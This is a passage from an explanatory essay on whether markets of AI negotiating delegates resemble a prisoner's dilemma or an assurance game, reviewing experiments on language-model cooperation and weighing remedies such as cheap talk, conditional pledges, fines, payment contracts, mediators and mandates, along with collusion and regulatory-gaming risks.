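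GPT-4o had the lowest average in the plain versions of both games. It cooperated too often for its own good in the prisoner's dilemma, and it often failed to settle on hunting the stag in the stag hunt. So when a model loses to its competitors in the market, we can't tell from the losses whether it was too cooperative or not cooperative enough.

Whether cooperation rises or falls helps tell the two games apart, but the direction can depend on the starting point. If the simulation had begun with cooperation below the tipping share, the average payoff could have fallen, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. A fall therefore fits both games, while a rise to full cooperation is hard to reconcile with a prisoner's dilemma. A better test would start the same simulation from several mixtures, including one made up almost entirely of cooperative models.

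The behaviour of individual models also offers something like the second-mover test. In another version of the games, each model met a new partner every round and could see that partner's recent history. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a principal using one of these models couldn't count on a good record being enough to earn cooperation.

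### Models that misread the game

A principal might ask a language model which game they are in. Atella-Suri and Kube gave their two decision problems to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast, 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

Their advice on the weakest-link game is more revealing, because once the others' choices are known, the correct answer is to match the lowest contribution. Gemini gave this advice every time when the researchers asked for a choice at each level. ChatGPT did so in 45% of cases, and in 53% it recommended giving nothing whatever the others did. If the other three give 20, giving nothing earns 20 instead of the 32 from matching them. ChatGPT was treating an assurance game as though it were a prisoner's dilemma. Both models are now several releases old,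 but the error would be serious in any adviser, because a principal that accepts the advice will choose a self-serving delegate even when it is sure that the others are cooperative.

Learning from experience has a similar weakness. Mammadli and colleagues tested several methods that pick a model for each round and learn from the result. The most successful was a simple algorithm that tries different models and increasingly favours those that have earned high payoffs, although it did worse than the best single model. Such an algorithm learns which models do best against the opponents it meets. In a market where every other delegate is self-serving, it would correctly learn to use a self-serving one, but it would get no data on how two cooperative delegates do together.

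Their ten open-weight models played a stag hunt but no prisoner's dilemma, so the study can't compare the two games. But it shows that cost can change which model a firm should pick. Qwen3.5 35B earned the most in the stag hunt, averaging 77.2 out of 100 against the other models. When the researchers weighted running cost equally with earnings, it fell to eighth, and the much smaller Granite4.1 3B came first. If firms switch models because prices changed, an observer might wrongly conclude that their strategy changed.

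In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated which strategies would spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on the model that wrote them. An instruction such as "be cooperative" can therefore produce a successful delegate with one model and an easily exploited one with another, so it is hard to generalize from any one set of models.

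Chance is another difficulty. Mammadli and colleagues found that in single-round games, the number of model pairs they could reliably tell apart kept growing until about 150 runs per match-up. CoopEval ran each combination three times. Its overall averages draw on more than 50,000 decisions, so they are much more trustworthy than any one model's score in any one game.

### From small games to markets

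Researchers chose the payoffs in all of these experiments, so the results can show how people and models behave in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but not which game a real market resembles. A model's defection when T is 3 and R is 2 is not evidence that a purchasing agent gains by overstating its firm's needs to an honest partner. Someone would have to measure those payoffs in the market itself.

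The models also receive the payoffs in writing and often recognise the game. Tewolde and colleagues removed the usual names and labelled the moves with codes, but in one reply Gemini still called the game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and worked out that defection was dominant. A delegate negotiating delivery dates isn't given written payoffs, so it might cooperate because it doesn't notice a chance to cheat, or cheat because it misjudges how the other side will react.

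Real delegates also have many more options. They can shade a report slightly, delay an answer or withhold a fact, which exposes them to small temptations like those in the Traveler's Dilemma. They can also talk, whereas the models in Mammadli and colleagues' games only submit moves, which the researchers note leaves out persuasion and its risks. Average payoffs also leave out rare disasters, such as a fine or the loss of a firm's reputation. Any of these could reduce the value of exploiting a cooperator enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, while easy concealment could do the opposite.

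A firm could learn more about which game it is in by testing its own agents on a partner known to be honest. Suppose the motor maker used an honest purchasing agent in some months and an overstating one in others, chosen at random. If it earned about $300,000 in the honest months and $500,000 in the others, T would exceed R. If it earned only $200,000 in the overstating months, cooperation would be the better reply. The test would need to last long enough for the partner to notice and respond, because the motor maker would face that response if it switched permanently to the overstating agent. The test would also harm an honest partner, and one firm's result wouldn't establish the payoffs for other firms.

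Regulation might provide a less harmful test. Suppose a regulator required firms in a market to use honest agents for two years and then lifted the requirement. Each firm would have just seen its rivals use honest agents, so it would have good reason to expect them to continue. If most firms kept their honest agents, an assurance game would be the better explanation. If the first firms to switch earned more than the rest while most of their rivals were still honest, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma. Earnings have to be compared that early because once many firms have switched, self-serving agents earn more in both games.

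## Remedies under each diagnosis

A remedy for an assurance game needs to change only what principals expect of each other and can end once it has succeeded, while a remedy for a prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs and keep them changed.

### Talk before the choice

The easiest remedy is for principals to tell each other what they intend to do. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such messages can be uninformative even in an assurance game. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out his argument with payoffs of T = 8, R = 9, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who intends to defect gets 8 if the other side cooperates and 7 if it doesn't, so they will promise to cooperate, just as an honest player would. The objection applies whenever T > P, so it applies to the partner manufacturers,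 for whom T = 2 and P = 1.

The reply is that a player who expects others to believe the promise does best to keep it, because keeping it pays 9 and breaking it pays 8. Both arguments are consistent, so the question is empirical. Charness tested it with 252 people in Barcelona. In some sessions, one member of each pair sent a written message about their intended move before both chose. The stag hunts paid R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, with S at 50, 10 or 0. The prisoner's dilemma paid R = 90, T = 120, P = 70 and S = 10.

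| | Promised to cooperate | Cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunts without messages | – | 29–40% | 13–21% |
| Stag hunts with messages | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with messages | 79% | 10% | 2% |

People in the stag hunts mostly kept their promises and believed other people's. In the prisoner's dilemma they made nearly as many promises, but rarely kept them or believed other people's.

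When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, the results were erratic and closer to Aumann's prediction. Someone who has already decided to defect has a reason to lie, while someone who is still undecided may cooperate because they expect the other side to believe them. Principals should therefore talk before they configure their agents, since a firm that describes an agent it has already built is in a weaker position.

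*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports less encouraging results from an experiment in which both players sent messages. By Charness's account, players who had both promised to cooperate did so only 50% of the time when T was 900 and P was 700, but 96% of the time when T and P were both 800 and a defector gained nothing by lying. So talk helps in an assurance game, but less when a defector benefits from the other side's trust. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, found that when messages aren't credible, letting people see what the other side did in the previous round works better.

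Communication also raises cooperation among language models. In a pilot study from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four different models played a stag hunt together, and one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that messages raised cooperation by 18 to 24 percentage points in every game they tried, including the prisoner's dilemma. Their four small models played ten rounds and exchanged a sentence before each one. Without messages, two of the models switched between cooperating and defecting almost every round, even in games where one move was dominant. The messages may therefore have steadied erratic play rather than changed a considered decision, so a principal in a prisoner's dilemma may not see the same effect with a more capable agent.

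### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

A conditional pledge removes the risk of cooperating alone. Suppose 100 principals are in an assurance game with a tipping share of one half, and a pledge to use cooperative delegates takes effect only once 60 of them have signed. An early signer risks nothing, because the pledge doesn't bind it until enough others have joined. Once 60 have signed, keeping the pledge is each signer's best reply, so signing is never worse than not signing, and nobody has to enforce the pledge.

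In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to enforce the pledge, and even then people can free-ride on it. In the public goods game from Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, four people have 20 tokens each, and every token in the common pot pays 0.4 to each of them. Suppose a legally binding pledge to contribute everything takes effect once three people sign. If two have signed, a third raises their own payoff from 20 to 24 by joining. Once three have signed, the fourth gets 32 by joining and 44 by staying out, so everyone would like to be the one who stays out, as in a game of chicken. Requiring all four signatures would prevent this, but then any one person could block the agreement.

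A less ambitious agreement may do more good. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups chose between playing a prisoner's dilemma and a "tipping game". The best possible outcome was better in the prisoner's dilemma, but the tipping game had a better equilibrium. Groups did significantly better when they chose the tipping game, yet many repeatedly chose the prisoner's dilemma. Firms negotiating a standard for their agents could make the same mistake by choosing a strict standard that each would break instead of a modest one that each would want to keep.

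### Agreeing on which agents to build

Principals who all want cooperative delegates may still build ones that fail to cooperate with each other. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two firms each choose whether their negotiating agents communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If the formats differ, each firm loses 2.

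Standards of fairness can clash in the same way. Suppose one manufacturer's agent treats an equal split of scarce components as fair, while the other's treats a split by need as fair. Each will see the other as cheating, and if both punish unfair conduct, two well-meant conditional delegates will end up in mutual defection. The firms have to agree on what counts as cheating as well as how to punish it.

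Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could settle the choice of format by tossing a coin and telling both firms the result. Neither firm would gain by ignoring the result, and each would expect to earn 4. The mediator could instead promise the first firm a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second firm doesn't. Ordinary language would then be the first firm's better choice whatever the second firm did, so the second firm would use it too, and the mediator would never have to pay the bonus.

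The same idea could work as insurance for the partner manufacturers. Suppose a trusted third party promises 1.5 to any firm whose honest agent meets an overstating one. This raises S from 0 to 1.5, which is above P = 1, so honesty becomes dominant and no firm makes a claim. If T were 5, the same promise would produce a game of chicken, in which a firm could still gain by overstating its needs to an honest partner and the insurer might have to pay every month.

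### Temporary incentives

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) tested whether a higher reward could get groups out of a bad equilibrium, and whether the improvement would last once the reward fell again. Groups of four played a minimum-effort game in which everyone received a bonus based on the lowest effort in the group. After ten rounds with a low bonus, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 groups. The researchers then raised the bonus for 38 of these groups. Ten rounds later, all four members were making the maximum effort in 15 groups, while the lowest effort was still zero in 11.

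A bigger increase in the bonus was no more effective. The largest increase brought 7 of 24 groups to the maximum, while the smaller ones brought 8 of 14. Groups whose bonus stayed the same did not improve. The increase therefore seems to have worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move together.

The bonus later went back to its original level for ten groups. Eight of them had risen above zero by then, and four of those eight kept their gains while the other four slipped back. A temporary incentive can have a lasting effect, but a regulator that withdraws one should be ready to restore it.

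Even a penalty too small to deter anyone can help. In *Expressive Law*, Bohnet and Cooter (2003) told participants that one of their options carried a penalty, applied 10% of the time and too small to change the equilibria. It had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game behaviour jumped to the better equilibrium. The penalty had a stronger effect when fewer people had to cooperate to move the group to that equilibrium.

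For the partner manufacturers, a fine of 0.5 on overstating would reduce the tipping share from one half to one quarter. A fine above 1 would make honesty dominant. Once both firms had switched to honest agents, the regulator could abolish the fine, because R > T without it.

### How large a fine has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, a fine has to be larger and has to stay. Suppose every principal with a self-serving delegate pays a fine f. This lowers T to T − f and P to P − f, and leaves R and S unchanged. A cooperative delegate is then the better choice:

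- against a cooperative delegate, if f > T − R
- against a self-serving delegate, if f > P − S.

Cooperation is dominant only if the fine f exceeds both amounts. If f is below both, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so principals keep their self-serving delegates and pay the fine. If f is between them, the result depends on which amount is larger, as the table shows for f = 1.5.

| T, R, P, S before the fine | T − R | P − S | T, R, P, S after the fine | New game |
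|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | Assurance game |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Chicken |

In the new assurance game, the tipping share is one half. A conditional pledge could now bring principals to the good equilibrium, although they would have broken the pledge without the fine. In the game of chicken, a pledge doesn't help, because a principal who believes the pledge will still want a self-serving delegate. With either set of payoffs, a fine above 2 makes cooperation dominant.

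These figures assume that every self-serving delegate is caught. If inspectors catch only one in five, the fine has to be five times as large. For the manufacturers with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in units of $100,000, the fine would have to be more than $1 million for each month of overstating. Nobody pays it if everyone cooperates, but the regulator has to keep inspecting, because otherwise each firm could again gain by switching to a self-serving agent.

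### Payment contracts

Principals can also create the penalty themselves. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. The two agents can sign a contract that requires a defector to pay the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
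|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | −1 | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 |
| **Defects** | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | −2 |

The contract makes cooperation dominant. Each agent expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both have a reason to sign. The payment, like a fine, has to exceed both T − R and P − S. For the manufacturers, whose payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, it has to be more than 2. If both defect, the payment doesn't leave the pair poorer, as a fine would.

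A contract of this kind changes what the agents earn but leaves them free to choose what they do. That makes more agreements possible. In one of the paper's test environments, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. No agent would agree to clean the river for nothing, but one may agree to do it for a share of the apples.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent can propose a contract, any other can veto it, and the contract can depend on enough detail, every subgame perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total payoff. The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proposer could demand a signing payment of just under 2, leaving itself with almost 5. The other firm would accept barely more than the 1 it would get without a contract.

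The contract also has to bind both sides. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. They add that some losses, such as an item with sentimental value, are hard to compensate with money. Someone also has to be able to detect defection, which is difficult if the defection is a slightly exaggerated order.

### Mediators

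A mediator, as Tewolde and colleagues use the term, is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it and publishes in advance what it will do. In the manufacturers' prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate on behalf of both firms if both use it, and defect on behalf of a firm that uses it alone. The payoffs to the firm on the left are then:

| | Other firm uses the mediator | Other firm defects on its own |
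|---|---|---|
| **Uses the mediator** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defects on its own** | 1 | 1 |

The mediator treats its clients as the flexible lawyer treats other flexible lawyers, but it can easily recognise them because it knows who hired it. A firm loses nothing by using the mediator, even if the other firm doesn't. But in that case it gains nothing either, so it is still an equilibrium for both firms to defect on their own.

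If the mediator charges a fee of 0.1, a firm that is the only one using it earns 0.9 instead of 1, and the choice between the mediator and defection becomes an assurance game with a tipping share of 5%. Repeated dealings have a similar effect. If the chance of another round is 0.8, the choice between always defecting and cooperating until the other side defects is an assurance game with a tipping share of about 14%.

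Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation among self-interested players, but they point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. In their version of contracting, for example, players can all defect and reject every contract, because one player's approval changes nothing if the others refuse. Principals therefore still have to reach the cooperative equilibrium. With one of these mechanisms in place, talk and conditional pledges can help them do so, although both fail in the original prisoner's dilemma.

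### Bans and mandates

A platform or regulator could instead restrict which delegates principals may use. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two firms each choose an expensive or a cheap model to bargain over a contract, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power to the second firm. In equilibrium, both firms choose cheap models, the second firm uses the tool, and each earns 3.90. They would earn 3.91 and 4.23 with expensive models and no tool.

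With the tool banned, both firms still choose cheap models and earn 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm is slightly worse off and might oppose the ban unless the first firm compensates it.

A mandate that covers only some participants can fail altogether. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated groups of five in which AI agents replaced some of a player's four neighbours. A player who put 1 into the common pot got r/5 back from that contribution, where r is the factor by which the pot multiplies contributions, so contributing was worthwhile only if r was at least 5.

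When a rule forced all AI agents to contribute, this threshold stayed at 5. The agents' contributions made players richer but did not change the return on a player's own contribution. When players controlled the agents around them, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only a third rule changed the players' behaviour, which was for agents to copy the player they were grouped with. If half of a player's neighbours copy it, its decision to contribute brings in two further contributions, so it gets back 3r/5 and the threshold falls to about 1.7. In general, if k is the number of neighbours and ρ the share that are AI agents, contributing pays when

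r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

*Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's press release about the study, says in its subtitle that AI agents override human greed, but that was true under only one of the three rules.

The agents in this simulation are extra participants who pay for their own contributions, rather than delegates, so a player loses nothing by making them generous. If a mandate covered every principal's delegate and nobody could evade it, there would be no self-serving delegates left. The simulation is closer to a mandate that covers only some firms. The remaining firms would still have a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game they would cooperate too once the mandate covered more than the tipping share. The rule that worked is a form of conditional cooperation, and it requires agents to know how the player really behaves.

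### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an industry association treats a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as an assurance game and asks its members to announce that they will use honest agents. If nobody believes the announcements, every firm goes on earning 1. If some firms believe them and use honest agents, those firms earn 0 against rivals that break their word, and the rivals earn 5. Temporary enforcement would appear to succeed, but the firms would return to overstating once it ended.

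Firms that mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may pay for permanent inspections they don't need. If inspections cost each firm 0.5 a month, each earns 2.5 instead of 3. If the firms conclude that cooperation is impossible and all choose self-serving agents, each earns only 1. Complicated remedies can also fail. In CoopEval's stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the coordination problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models in the test. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

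A regulator that doesn't know which game it faces can compare the average payoffs of a pledge and permanent enforcement. Let z be the probability that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Assume that a pledge always works in an assurance game and never works in a prisoner's dilemma, and that permanent enforcement works in both at a cost of c per firm. A pledge then yields 3 − 2z per firm on average, and enforcement yields 3 − c. Enforcement is the better policy if c < 2z. If c is 0.5, enforcement is better when the chance of a prisoner's dilemma is above 25%.

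But the regulator could start with a conditional pledge and a small penalty, and add heavier enforcement only if they fail. Bohnet and Cooter's results suggest that a clear response to a penalty too small to deter would be evidence of an assurance game. A failure would be harder to interpret, because some of Brandts and Cooper's groups also stayed at zero in a game where nobody gained by defecting.

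### When delegates cooperate against outsiders

Cooperation that benefits principals can harm the public, as when sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high. Competition authorities want such sellers to stay in a prisoner's dilemma, and every remedy that helps delegates cooperate could also help a cartel.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, study when firms cannot collude even if they delegate their decisions to a shared intermediary, such as a platform. A powerful intermediary can punish any firm that leaves, so it can sustain any arrangement that gives each firm at least what that firm could guarantee itself alone. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices. If only one charges low prices, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Charging low prices is each seller's dominant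 strategy and guarantees it at least 1. The intermediary can still sustain high prices by threatening to set the remaining seller's prices low if the other leaves.

One way to rule this out is to make every other outcome give the two sellers a lower total than the 2 they can guarantee by competing. A fine of 2.5 on each seller that charges a high price isn't enough. If both charge high prices, each earns only 0.5, but they could take turns undercutting each other. The one undercutting would earn 5 and the other would lose 2.5, an average of 1.25 each, compared with 1 each from competing. The fine has to be above 3 to stop this too.

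The example shows that making competing dominant is not enough to prevent collusion. It is also not always necessary, since Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg find that the fines needed to rule out collusion are often far smaller than those needed for dominance.

### Gaming the regulator

Firms may also try to influence which rules a regulator chooses. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates a regulator that picks the fairest of several sets of market rules, knowing that two firms will then choose the AI models that serve them best. In the paper's example, the firms can use four models, and under the fairest rules they earn 0.49 and 0.50. The first firm then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, it would use the new model and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to another set of rules with a score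 of 0.990. Neither firm uses the fifth model under these rules, but the first now earns 0.52 and the second 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 simulations of this kind. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one firm and harmed the other, neither firm ended up using it. The regulator couldn't avoid the problem by ignoring new models, because keeping the old rules worsened its score on its own measure in roughly 40% of cases. The simulations show only that firms could profit from such releases, not that any firm has tried. A regulator with the power to exclude the fifth model from the market could have kept both the original rules and the original outcome.

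New models can also make an existing fine too small. In the manufacturers' prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2.5 makes honesty dominant when T, the payoff from overstating to an honest partner, is 5. If a better model raises T to 6, the fine has to be above 3.
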